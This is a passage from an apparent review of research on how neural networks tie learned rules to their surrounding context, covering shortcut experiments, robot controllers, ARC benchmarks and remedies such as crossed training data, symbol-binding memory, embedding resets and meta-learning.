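The bound gives no guarantee out of distribution. The out-of-distribution argument assumes a learner that selects the shortest rule that fits the training data. If an intermediate value in the trace always equals the final answer during training, "copy that value" fits the data and may be shorter than the rule for calculating the answer.

The paper proves that such a rule must depend on the surrounding text. Suppose the learner has found a rule for the whole trace that is shorter than any rule that can solve the training subproblems from their own text alone. If the learned rule still gave all the right answers when it was given each training subproblem on its own, it would be one of those rules and also shorter than all of them, which is impossible. The learned rule must therefore fail on at least one subproblem that it solved correctly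 inside a longer trace.

This argument rests on the assumption that a subproblem's answer depends only on its own description. This is true of square(4), but not of translating an ambiguous word, unless the description includes the sentence containing it. The guarantee for the recursive model also covers only subproblems it solved correctly in training. Its answers to those stay the same when the surrounding text changes, but it may still fail on new subproblems.

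Real networks are trained with gradients, not by searching for the shortest description. Gradient training has its own simplicity bias, which may favour different rules, so experiments are needed to test whether networks behave as the argument predicts.

### Longer calculations

The researchers trained six-layer transformers with about 10.65 million parameters on randomly generated expressions. On new expressions from the same generator, the recursive model did better than the chain-of-thought model when training examples were scarce, but both became nearly perfect with more examples.

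In the length test, the training traces had at most 595 tokens. The table shows how often each model gave the correct final answer on longer ones:

| Length of trace, relative to 595 tokens | Recursive model | Chain-of-thought model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 (within the training range) | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 95.7% | 6.2% |
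| more than 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The chain-of-thought model's accuracy fell to about the level of guessing a digit. The recursive model got worse on the longest traces partly because some of their subproblems were longer than any in training. When the researchers left out expressions with such subproblems, its accuracy in the last row rose to 85.0%.

These results are weaker evidence of a shortcut than they seem, because both models had a separate learned vector for each absolute position. Traces much longer than 595 tokens use vectors that had not been trained in the chain-of-thought model. The recursive model restarts its position numbering for each subproblem, and no subproblem in its training data was longer than 115 tokens. Singh and colleagues' networks with this kind of encoding also failed on longer strings, even when the items were random. The chain-of-thought model might therefore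 have failed even if it had not learned to use irrelevant text.

### Six planted shortcuts

A second set of experiments identifies the cause more directly. The researchers added to the trace a signal that always agreed with the answer in training but no longer predicted it in the test. The chain-of-thought model could use the signal, but the recursive model's text for the main problem did not contain it.

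In the first construction, the main problem was add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z is a longer calculation with the result z. The researchers chose Y so that the answer always equalled z. If z = 3, squaring twice gives 81, which is 1 modulo 10, so they set Y to 2 and the answer was 3. A model could get this right by adding 1 and 2, or by copying the 3 from earlier in the trace. In the test, they chose Y at random. If Y is 5, the correct answer is 6, but a model that copies still gives 3. The recursive model cannot copy z because it receives only the 1, which could also have come from z = 1, 7 or 9.

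The other constructions used different signals. The table gives results for 300 test expressions per construction, including the chain-of-thought model's shortcut rate:

| Planted signal | Recursive model, accuracy | Chain-of-thought model, accuracy | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result of an inner calculation | 87.3% | 7.0% | 92.7% |
| A number inside a hidden intermediate step | 86.0% | 0.3% | 99.3% |
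| The sum of the first three inner results | 95.7% | 10.3% | 88.0% |
| The sum of the last three inner results | 99.7% | 1.0% | 79.7% |
| The sum of the positions where an inner result is 0 | 97.0% | 14.7% | 69.7% |
| Whether the answer is at an odd or even position | 99.7% | 9.7% | 90.3% |

All sums are modulo 10. The chain-of-thought model scored at least 99.7% in distribution in every construction. Its high shortcut rates in the test show that most of its errors came from the planted signals, not from a general inability to handle changed inputs. Some of these signals are not obviously simple. For example, adding up the positions of all the zeros seems harder than adding two digits, yet the network's answer usually matched that sum.

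The recursive model did better because of what the researchers hid from it. In variants they left out of the main comparison, the text for the main problem contained enough information to recover the planted signal, so the recursive model could learn the shortcut too. In other variants, that text did not contain enough information to determine the answer, so the recursive model could fail without any shortcut. Separating subproblems therefore helps only if the text for each one includes everything needed to solve it and excludes anything that could mislead the model. The training traces also marked where to divide each calculation, which a model working on an ordinary question would have to work out itself.

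### Tracing errors in ordinary reasoning

Researchers don't plant the shortcuts in an ordinary language model, so they have to find out which associations it may have memorised. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, looked for them in the pretraining text. For each token in a reasoning step, their method, STIM, tests whether the model's preferences match how often words occur together in that text.

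For each token, STIM takes the 20 candidates that the model considered most likely and calculates

score = ρ(model's probabilities, frequencies in the pretraining text)

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if both lists put the candidates in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. With only four candidates, if the two lists agree except that the second and third are swapped, the score is 0.8. STIM calculates three scores, which differ in the frequencies they use:

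- **Local:** how often the candidate follows the words immediately before it. STIM uses the longest such sequence that occurs in the pretraining text together with the token the model chose.
- **Mid-range:** how often the candidate occurs with the five most influential tokens in the answer so far.
- **Long-range:** how often it occurs with the five most influential tokens in the question.

The source with the highest of the three scores counts as dominant. In one example, the model counted the fruit in a list and wrongly wrote that "pitanga" appeared 5 times. The local score for "5" was 0.81, the mid-range score 0.24 and the long-range score 0.03. The phrase "appearing 5" is common in the pretraining text, and Li and colleagues conclude that it influenced the model more than the list did.

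They tested the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, whose pretraining text is open to search, on four tasks. Each task had a usual version and a rare one, for example with larger numbers, binary numbers or less common fruit. For wrong answers, one model found the first faulty step and GPT-4o marked the wrong tokens in it. The last two columns give the share of these tokens for which the local score was the highest:

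| Task | Accuracy, usual version | Accuracy, rare version | Local source, usual version | Local source, rare version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems in arithmetic | 82.0% | 25.6% | 67.3% | 47.4% |
| Calculating a formula | 89.8% | 39.3% | 51.7% | 44.3% |
| Counting items in a list | 43.1% | 19.2% | 52.0% | 66.3% |
| Capitalising book titles | 26.7% | 53.1% | 64.7% | 64.9% |

Local associations were the most common source in every row. Writing out the steps could also lower accuracy. On the usual book titles, the model scored 87.5% when it answered directly but 26.7% when it reasoned step by step. Li and colleagues suggest that it could recall familiar titles whole, while each intermediate step gave it another chance to make a mistake.

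Correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones in the usual versions, presumably because the memorised pattern was often right, but lower scores in the rare versions. STIM was better than chance at finding errors but far from reliable. At least one of the three highest-scoring tokens was wrong in 56.6% of the faulty steps, compared with 38.4% for tokens chosen at random.

The scores are correlations, so they cannot show that a memorised phrase caused an error. Any good language model gives higher probabilities to common continuations, and one of the three sources must score highest even if all the scores are low. The rare versions also made some tasks harder in other ways, since binary arithmetic is difficult whatever a model has memorised. A stronger test would change the words just before a wrong token without changing the problem, and check whether the error disappears.

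## Rules in grids, games, images and robot scenes

In a photograph, a board game or a robot's view of a table, the context is often spatial, such as the background, the camera angle or the square an object stands on. A network can tie an answer to this context just as it can tie k to the frame m_n.

### Animals at familiar and new camera sites

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used pictures from automatic wildlife cameras to test how well a network recognises animals in new places. Each camera stays in one spot, so its background hardly changes.

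They trained a network on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest. They then tested it on pictures taken at the same sites on other days, and on pictures from nine new sites:

| Pictures | Error at training sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The mix of species was similar at the old and new sites, so it probably does not explain the difference. Cropping removed most of the scenery and roughly halved both error rates, but the network still made more than twice as many errors at new sites, so scenery is unlikely to be the whole cause. Sites also differ in light, camera type and angle, and cropping does not remove these differences.

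The new sites replaced the familiar context with an unseen one, so this was not a crossed test. The error rates therefore do not show how often the network named the animal that usually appeared against a particular background.

### A board game with hidden rules

In the Game of Hidden Rules, a player moves nine coloured shapes from a 6 × 6 board into four buckets at the corners. A hidden rule, such as one that assigns a bucket to each colour, determines which moves the game accepts. The player must find the rule by trial and error. In *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules*, Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained separate transformers for each rule, penalising each rejected move.

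They compared two ways of describing the board to the network:

- **Feature maps:** the network receives eight maps of the board, one for each of the four colours and four shapes. A red star puts a 1 at its position in the red map and in the star map, and every empty square is 0 in all eight.
- **Objects:** the network receives a separate list of numbers for each object, with 4 for its colour, 4 for its shape, 6 for its column and 6 for its row.

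To test the feature maps, the researchers trained networks with objects on only half of the squares, arranged like the white squares of a checkerboard. In the test, at least one object stood on a square not used in training. The networks typically got 25% to 35% of their moves wrong on the familiar squares, and commonly 55% to 75% on the full board. The error rate exceeded 80% for several rules that depend on location, including rules that send objects from each quarter of the board to a particular bucket, for which choosing a bucket at random would be wrong 75% of the time.

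Mathew and colleagues conclude that these networks stored templates for particular locations instead of learning a more abstract rule. They infer this from the networks' behaviour, and in one place call it only a possible explanation.

A second experiment, in which the researchers trained networks on one rule and then another, gives the idea some support. With feature maps, earlier training sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, even when the two rules were closely related. In several cases, a network that had already learned to use the buckets in clockwise order took longer to relearn that rule than an untrained network took to learn it. The researchers suggest that the networks had learned different location-based habits in different training runs.

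However, the feature maps make poor performance on new squares almost certain. All eight numbers for an unused square are 0 throughout training, so the weights from them receive no gradient, just as in Tupper and Shahriari's networks with unseen letters. The network also has one output for each pair of square and bucket, 144 in total, and half of these were never available as moves in training. A network could recognise that red objects belong in a certain bucket and still have no trained output for moving a red star there from a new square. The test therefore shows that the networks' knowledge was tied to particular squares, but it cannot show whether they failed because they had memorised a template or because the weights for new squares were untrained.

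The error rates may also exaggerate the failure. The network's record of past moves contains only accepted ones, so its input stays the same after a rejected move. A network that always chose its highest-ranked move would then repeat the same mistake.

Whether position matters also depends on the rule. A network should ignore an object's position if the rule assigns a bucket to each colour, but it needs the position if the rule assigns a bucket to each quarter of the board. In the second case, the hard part is treating a new square like its neighbours.

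The researchers trained the object version on boards with 9 objects and tested it on boards with 16. The error rate rose only modestly for rules about colour or shape, and often much more for rules about the order of moves. These results cannot show which description makes a network less dependent on context, because one version was tested on new positions and the other on more crowded boards. The checkerboard test might have been easier for the object version, since every row and column contains some of the training squares. Training would have adjusted all 12 of that version's numbers for position, and only some pairings of row and column would have been new.

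Both versions took the same tests of learning a second rule, so these tests allow a fairer comparison. One target rule combined reading order with distance from the buckets. After training on two simpler rules, one for each part, the object version needed about a fifth of the usual number of moves to learn the combination, while the feature-map version gained little. The object version also benefited more consistently from related rules, although unrelated ones could slow it down. This suggests that it learned something more reusable. But the tests measure how soon a network begins a run of correct moves on a new rule, not whether an old rule still works in new surroundings.

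### Robots with a misleading view

*When Listening Becomes Easier* used a crossed test on its robot controllers. In the main experiment, a simulated robot learned two tasks, each filmed from a different camera angle, and was then tested with the angles swapped. The researchers counted a trial as a shortcut if the robot's gripper was nearer the wrong bowl when it first closed.

They then trained the controllers again with a method that discourages use of the cue. The table gives percentages before and after this change, averaged over three training runs:

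| Controller | Success, usual view | Success, crossed view | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 62 → 74 | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37 → 66 | 4 → 64 | 45 → 0 |
| MiniVLA | 50 → 44 | 0 → 26 | 100 → 0 |
| π0 | 70 → 69 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 |
| π0.5 | 66 → 45 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 |

Before the change, π0 attempted the wrong task in nearly every crossed trial. It could carry out both tasks, but the camera angle determined which one it attempted. SmolVLA also failed in 90% of crossed trials, yet it never reached for the bowl paired with the camera view. It was therefore not using the camera angle as a shortcut, although its low success rate alone would have suggested that it was.

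All of these controllers learned from the same demonstrations, so the training data did not determine the shortcut rate alone. SmolVLA-V1 differs from SmolVLA only in the pretrained vision-language model it builds on, and its shortcut rate was 45 points higher. The researchers looked for the source of such differences in the hidden states that produce the robot's movements. For a crossed input, they calculated

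m = (distance to task state − distance to cue state) / distance between the two states

The task state is the average hidden state when the instructed task appears with its usual view. The cue state is the average hidden state when the other task appears with its own usual view. If a hidden state is 3 units from the task state and 1 from the cue state, and those two are 4 units apart, then m = 0.5. A positive m means the hidden state is closer to the cue state, which belongs to the wrong task. Across 21 combinations of controller and camera angle, m had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the shortcut rate.

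The researchers then blocked attention to the picture or the instruction, one layer at a time. In the early layers of the three controllers tested this way, information from the picture moved the hidden state towards the wrong task. In SmolVLA, later layers used the instruction to move it back. In the controllers that relied on the shortcut, this effect was weak or went in the wrong direction.

The remedy, called task scrubbing, does not delete the cue from the pictures. It adds a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the visual representation alone, and the total loss becomes

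L = L_action + w L_task

where L_task is the classifier's loss and w sets its weight. The classifier learns to reduce L_task. The visual part of the network receives the gradient of L_task with its sign reversed, so it learns to make the classifier fail. The visual representation of the task therefore keeps changing during training, while the instruction remains a stable guide. After training, a new classifier could still identify the task from the visual representation. The controllers had not lost the information about the cue, but they relied on it much less.

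The method was not fully reliable. For π0.5, one of the three training runs kept a shortcut rate of about 90%, and success with the usual view fell by 21 points. The researchers also chose w for each controller partly by its success in crossed trials, which makes the results look better than they would if nobody knew the cue in advance. Every experiment involved only two tasks.

A physical robot that had to put a cup on the left or right produced a similar result. In training, each cup colour always went with the same side. SmolVLA-V1 followed the colour in 17.5% of crossed trials. When a blue towel in the background also marked one of the sides, it succeeded every time with the usual pairings but followed the cues instead of the instruction in all 40 crossed trials. The two-weight model predicts this when the context's signal gets stronger. After task scrubbing, the robot carried out the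 instruction in all 40 crossed trials. These figures come from one trained network per condition.

### The same rule on a larger grid

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, is a set of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. Each original puzzle appears only once, so researchers cannot easily change a rule's surroundings while keeping the rule the same.

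In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) used a collection of programs that each generate many versions of one puzzle, with different colours, positions and grid sizes. One puzzle's rule is to join separate horizontal bars into a stack, whatever their number, length and colour.

The researchers trained three small language models on 123 such families of puzzles, using either small grids (up to 15 × 15) or larger ones. They then tested each model on new puzzles of both sizes. An answer counted only if every cell was right:

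| Model | Trained on small, tested on small | Trained on small, tested on large | Trained on large, tested on large | Trained on large, tested on small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 68.5% | 24.3% | 65.0% | 51.4% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE (14.3 billion, of which 2.7 billion are active at a time) | 53.1% | 12.7% | 42.4% | 36.4% |
| T5Gemma (about 2 billion) | 64.4% | 5.9% | 33.9% | 45.0% |

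Each model trained on small grids scored at least 40 points lower on large ones, although the transformations were the same. Qwen3 solved 65% of the large puzzles after training on large grids, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the drop. Training on large grids carried over better to small ones, and T5Gemma did better on small grids than on the large ones it had trained on.

The models may have learned transformations in a form that works only on small grids, or they may have learned to read and write only small grids. They process a grid as text, and a 25 × 25 grid has 625 cells, compared with 225 in a 15 × 15 grid. Rare errors add up over the extra cells, as they do in exact copying. If errors were independent and accuracy were 99.9% per cell, a model would complete 80% of the smaller grids and 54% of the larger ones correctly. Length seems to be a particular problem for T5Gemma. Its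 accuracy fell from 43.6% to 23.4% when it received four example pairs instead of one, even though more examples make the rule clearer. Qwen3's accuracy rose from 36.7% to 51.9% with the same change.

In another experiment, the models wrote a short Python program for the transformation, which was then run on the test grid. Few-shot accuracy rose from 33.7% to 59.0% for Qwen1.5-MoE and from 44.3% to 52.3% for Qwen3. A program for a large grid can be as short as one for a small grid, so asking models trained on small grids to write programs for large ones could test whether output length causes the failure.

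The models did far worse on the original ARC puzzles. Qwen3 solved up to 54.4% of new puzzles from the families in its training data but at most 3.5% of the original evaluation set. The other two models solved at most 2.75% and 2% of that set. This drop is weaker evidence about context than the effect of changing the grid size, because the original puzzles also involve other transformations and may be harder. Nishat and colleagues did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so small differences in their results may be due to chance.

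### Frontier systems and unfamiliar rules

Small models' scores are a poor guide to what the strongest systems can do. ARC-AGI-2, a later version of the corpus, still consists of separate grid puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two people without special training solved each puzzle, and the organisers report leading scores only on hidden puzzles to limit memorisation. Faisal's (2026) news report on the December 2026 results, *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the winning score in that year's competition as 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. Four teams scored above 85%.

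ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple games. The player receives no instructions and must explore to find out how a game works and what its goal is (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). People can solve all of the games. The score reflects both the share of games a system completes and how many actions it takes compared with the number people need.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of results from September 2026 for the same model. They differ in the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and determines which earlier text it receives. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

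| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort than at maximum effort in the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and condensed its history. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the text passed 175,000 characters.

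This dependence on context differs from π0's reliance on the camera angle. A player cannot usually work out a game's rules from one screen, so a model that loses its record of earlier moves loses information it needs. The harness also affects comparisons between models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra's comparable figure is 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

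Faisal reports that by December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a provider adapter, and the winning entry in the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition had scored 72.56%.

These results are strong evidence that current systems can infer unfamiliar rules and use them. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it did not need to find a rule by trying everything. It kept notes on the positions of controls, the lengths of moving parts and the order of planned moves, in a compact notation it had devised for the game. Because the scored games were hidden, it is unlikely to have memorised their solutions.

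These scores are much weaker evidence about whether a model has learned any particular rule independently of its context. Suppose that in an invented game, only red blocks can move, and every red block is at the left edge. One model infers that red blocks move, and another infers that blocks at the left edge move. Both get a perfect score unless a red block appears somewhere else or a block of another colour appears at the left edge. Later levels may include such a case by chance, but the overall score combines those moves with all the others. One of Dimitriadis and Samothrakis's networks even got a perfect grid score while moving the wrong pixels.

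The games are also new only as wholes. A hidden maze may still use walls, guards and keys that work much as they did in the training games, so success does not show that the model could follow the same rule if a familiar-looking object behaved differently. Researchers would need a crossed test that keeps a game's mechanics but swaps the appearance of, say, the guards and the keys.

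## Ways to separate the rule from its context

Researchers have tried to stop neural networks from depending on context by changing their architecture, training data, training procedure or range of training tasks.

### Pairing each symbol with several contexts

The most direct remedy is to add crossed examples to the training data, so that k sometimes stands between p and q. In the two-weight model, performance on crossed examples improves at a rate proportional to their share of the training data, so raising that share from 1% to 10% makes it improve ten times as fast:

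| Crossed examples in training | Time to reach half strength on crossed examples | Frame weight at T = 10 | Output on agreeing examples at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34.7 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 0 | 0.63 |

The drawback, shown in the last column, is that the model learns ordinary examples more slowly because the frame helps less. At 50% the frame carries no information about the answer, so its weight stays at zero.

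Complete crossing requires a lot of data when there are many symbols, since 1,000 symbols and 1,000 frames make a million pairs. Partial crossing uses fewer pairs and still removes most of the benefit of the shortcut. If each frame appears equally often with g symbols, a network that uses only the frame can be right at most 1/g of the time, which is 50% for two symbols and 10% for ten.

The added examples should also differ from one another. In the two-weight model, which cannot distinguish between crossed examples, repeating the few existing ones ten times has nearly the same effect as adding new ones. A large network, however, may memorise the repeated examples.

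Small amounts of crossing between rule and context have worked in experiments. T5 learned to tell copied sequences from reversed ones when 1% of its training examples broke the link between vocabulary and answer. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on artificial sentences in which a word's position showed whether it was a noun or an adjective. A model could use the position or memorise each word's class. It learned to use the position only if some words could fill both roles, and in the main experiments 10% could. Crossing is not always necessary. Li and Webb's networks with large vocabularies passed the reversed-role test even when every symbol had a fixed role in training.

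Crossing removes only the cues that the experimenter chooses to cross. When Verma deleted the most predictive words from news articles, the classifier could still use writing style.

Knowing the rule may be enough when the harmful context is unknown. A researcher who generates the data can draw every feature that is not part of the rule independently and at random, which breaks every link between the target symbol and its surroundings. This is impossible with existing photographs or news articles, where an automated search such as UNMASK can suggest cues to cross, but only those it can represent. Memorization-aware training does not require identifying the cue, but it needs some examples in which the cue is wrong.

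If the context agrees with the rule in every training example, someone has to add information to separate them, either by collecting examples where they disagree or by specifying which parts of the input should not matter. Withholding the context, as in the recursive model, is one way to add that information.

### Separate memory for roles and symbols

A designer can also build the separation into the network. One option is to supply a comparison between symbols, as in the repetition tasks. Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols Through Binding in External Memory*, instead kept roles and symbols in separate columns of a memory. Their Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN) has an encoder that turns each picture into a vector and a recurrent network, called the controller, that gives the answers. The controller never receives the picture's vector.

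Each row of the memory holds a key, which the controller produces, and a value, which is the vector of a picture. When picture t arrives, the network takes these steps:

1. The encoder turns the picture into a vector z_t.
2. The controller uses its hidden state and whatever it retrieved at the previous step to produce a new key, a gate g_t between 0 and 1, and an answer.
3. The network compares z_t with every stored value v_i. A softmax over the dot products v_i · z_t gives a weight w_i for each row, and a second function gives a confidence c_i = σ(γ v_i · z_t + β). Here σ squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets γ and β.
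4. The network retrieves r_t = g_t Σ_i w_i (k_i, c_i), a weighted average of the stored keys and their confidences. The controller receives it at the next step.
5. The network adds the new key and z_t to the memory as a new row.

Suppose the pictures are dog, cat, dog. After two steps, the memory pairs key 1 with the dog and key 2 with the cat. If the second dog has a dot product of 4 with the stored dog and 0 with the stored cat, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02, so the network retrieves almost exactly key 1. If the pictures were dog, cat, cat, it would retrieve key 2. Pictures of a cup and a pen would give the same keys, because the controller produces the keys without information about what the pictures show.

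When the memory has only one row, the softmax weight of that row is 1 whether or not the new picture matches it, so only the confidence value c_i distinguishes "dog, dog" from "dog, cat". Consistent with this, when Webb and colleagues removed the confidence values, the network got worse at judging whether two pictures were the same and at matching pairs by that relation, but not at two tasks that only required finding the best match.

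Webb and colleagues used 100 pictures of written characters and withheld up to 98 of them from training. They then tested the ESBN on the withheld pictures in four tasks, including one with the patterns ABA, ABB and AAA. It scored at least 95% in all four, averaged over ten trained networks. In the most extreme case, it learned "same or different" from four problems made with two pictures and applied it to the other 98. The keys it produced in training and testing also overlapped heavily, as expected if they represent roles.

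These scores also depended partly on normalising the pictures' vectors within each problem. This step improved generalisation in nearly every comparison, including those with competing networks. In the pair-matching task, the researchers used their knowledge of the problem's structure to normalise each pair separately.

The strict separation also has a drawback. The controller receives only information about how similar a picture is to earlier ones, so it has no direct way to store a fact about one particular picture or to follow a rule that treats animals and tools differently. Webb and colleagues leave open whether the separation limits which rules the network can learn. They also showed the network one picture at a time, and a scene with many objects would require some way to pick out the objects first.

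They concluded that human-like abstraction requires the ability to bind symbols to roles, but their comparisons show that designers do not always have to build it in. A transformer and a relation network, which compares items in pairs, handled new pictures in some tasks when trained on more of the pictures. The relation network also learned a three-item task with 100,000 training problems after failing with 10,000. Li and Webb's perceptron also represented roles without a separate memory, though its tests included no new symbols. The ESBN's advantage is therefore clearest when training includes very few symbols or examples.

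### Resetting what the network stores about a symbol

Training can remove an ability that a network already has. Anand and colleagues examined checkpoints from several training runs of BERT, using sentences such as "The dog is happy". They replaced the embeddings of the noun and the adjective with random vectors, so that only the rest of the sentence indicated which word was the noun and which the adjective. Early in training, a simple classifier could use BERT's hidden states to distinguish the two. By the end, its accuracy had fallen to chance. When the noun and adjective were swapped, as in "The happy is dog", the hidden states came to reflect each word's usual part of speech more than its position.

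Active forgetting, which other researchers developed to help language models adapt to new languages, works against this change. Every k steps, the training program replaces all the embeddings with new random vectors and leaves the other weights alone. This erases associations stored in the embeddings, while attention weights that can use any embedding remain useful. Anand and colleagues mostly used k = 1,000. With a vocabulary of 10,000, each reset in effect gives the network 10,000 new symbols, so it never comes to rely on a fixed set.

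The drawback is that the network also loses useful facts about words. Temporary forgetting therefore resets the embeddings every k steps only for the first N steps, then lets them train normally. With k = 1,000 and N = 20,000, for example, there would be about 20 resets.

Anand and colleagues tested these schedules on their artificial sentences, with word frequencies skewed in the same way as the pictures in Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's experiment. The results for α = 1.5 were:

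| Training | Unseen tokens | Rare tokens | Common tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | fails | poor | good, from memory |
| Active forgetting | nearly perfect | good, from context | good, from context |
| Temporary forgetting | nearly perfect | nearly perfect | good, from memory |

If 10,000 tokens follow this distribution exactly, the most common one accounts for 39% of occurrences and the rarest for about one in 2.6 million. A model trained in the ordinary way can therefore fail on rare tokens and still score well overall. Penalising large weights, an earlier remedy for the loss of in-context learning, did not preserve the ability to handle unseen tokens.

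Both schedules need careful tuning. Performance dropped after every reset, and with α = 1.5, active forgetting took almost 60,000 steps to make the network prefer context for common tokens. Stopping the resets too early preserved the ability only some of the time, and finding good values of k and N for temporary forgetting required a search over many values.

They also adapted the method to a pretrained GPT-2. At each of 2,000 further training steps, they gave about 10% of the tokens random embeddings, then restored the original embeddings after the update. The model became much better at a simple syllogism in which a random vector stood for the subject, while ordinary further training barely helped. They call this a proof of concept, and nobody has yet shown that temporary forgetting works when pretraining a large model.

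Resetting embeddings also does not remove a network's dependence on some kinds of context. A network that can find a symbol only at familiar positions could keep this limitation through every reset, because the resets do not change the weights that encode position.

### Practising on many small languages

Meta-learning trains a network on many related tasks so that it learns how to approach new ones. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni used it to answer a challenge from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that anyone who understands "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John", and that neural networks do not explain why these abilities go together.

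Lake and Baroni trained a small transformer on 100,000 episodes, each with its own invented language. Every language had four words for colours and three function words, which repeat or rearrange the meanings of their neighbours. In one language, "dax" might mean red and "dax fep" might mean three red circles. In the next, "dax" might mean blue or be a function word. For each query, the network received 14 example phrases with their meanings and had to produce the right row of circles.

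Lake and Baroni's method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), pairs every word with many meanings across episodes. An association such as "dax means red" holds only within one episode, so memorising it does not help in the others. The network has to work out the current meaning from the examples, without changing its weights during the test.

Lake and Baroni gave the same kind of task to 25 people, who answered 80.7% of queries correctly. When the researchers sampled answers from the network's output probabilities, 82.4% were correct. The network from the best of ten training runs answered every query correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. The network also made some of the same errors as people, but this is weak evidence of human-like learning because its training data included typical human errors at about the human rate.

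They also applied MLC to SCAN, which turns instructions into sequences of actions, and COGS, which turns sentences into logical formulas. The table gives error rates:

| Test | Ordinary training | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, new uses of "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, new uses of "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, new uses of "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |
| COGS, new words and word combinations | 6.08% | 0.87% |

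MLC failed on every SCAN example that needed a longer output than those in training, and on every COGS example that needed one of three kinds of new sentence structure. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that the method does not let a standard network handle episodes unlike those in its training.

*Compositional-ARC* (2025) extended MLC to geometric transformations of grids. A small network learned to combine these transformations in new ways and outperformed leading general-purpose language models of the time. However, the grids had a fixed size and there were few transformations.

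### Failures inside and outside the training range

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, questioned how new Lake and Baroni's test languages were. They compared only the function rules, ignoring the particular words and colours. Of the 200 languages used for validation, 179 had a combination of rules that had already occurred in training. The network could therefore have memorised the combinations and used the examples only to find out which word went with which rule. In the three test languages where it did worst, it answered 41%, 52% and 54% of queries correctly.

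Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the version of the network trained without human-like errors. They kept the examples from Lake and Baroni's main test, wrote 100 new queries and tried each one with every assignment of words and colours. The network answered 51 of the queries correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some assignments and 25 under none.

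In one of these queries, "red surround blue after blue thrice", the correct answer is blue blue blue red blue red. The network gave this answer in 46% of assignments, or 70% if a second reading of the phrase also counts, although it could handle the same phrase with blue in place of red. Accuracy also depended on which colour the examples never combined with a function word. That colour is blue in this query, and accuracy was 62% when green replaced it and 16% when yellow did. The rule treats all colours alike, so the network had clearly tied it to particular symbols.

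Lake suggested that the fixed order of the examples might be responsible. Shuffling them raised accuracy on this query from 46% to 64%, but accuracy for yellow was still only 41%. Goodale and Mascarenhas count the effect of order as another failure of systematicity, but it is weaker evidence than the effect of colour because people are sensitive to order too. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that a meta-trained network learned a rule better from grouped examples than from mixed ones, as people do.

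In Lake and Baroni's training languages, every function produced between two and eight circles. Goodale and Mascarenhas replaced "repeat three times" with other numbers of repetitions. The network could not learn to repeat a colour once or nine times. For rules like these, outside the training range, it could not even copy an answer that was among its examples. Within the range, accuracy fell for longer outputs, which were also rarer in training.

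The failure at nine repetitions may be a problem with length, since the network had never written more than eight circles. That cannot explain the failure at one repetition, because the network had written single circles throughout training. The researchers also trained a new network without any rules that produced four circles. It was unreliable on those rules, although it had practised on rules that produced fewer circles and rules that produced more. When they made all lengths from two to eight equally common, the new network struggled to generalise at all.

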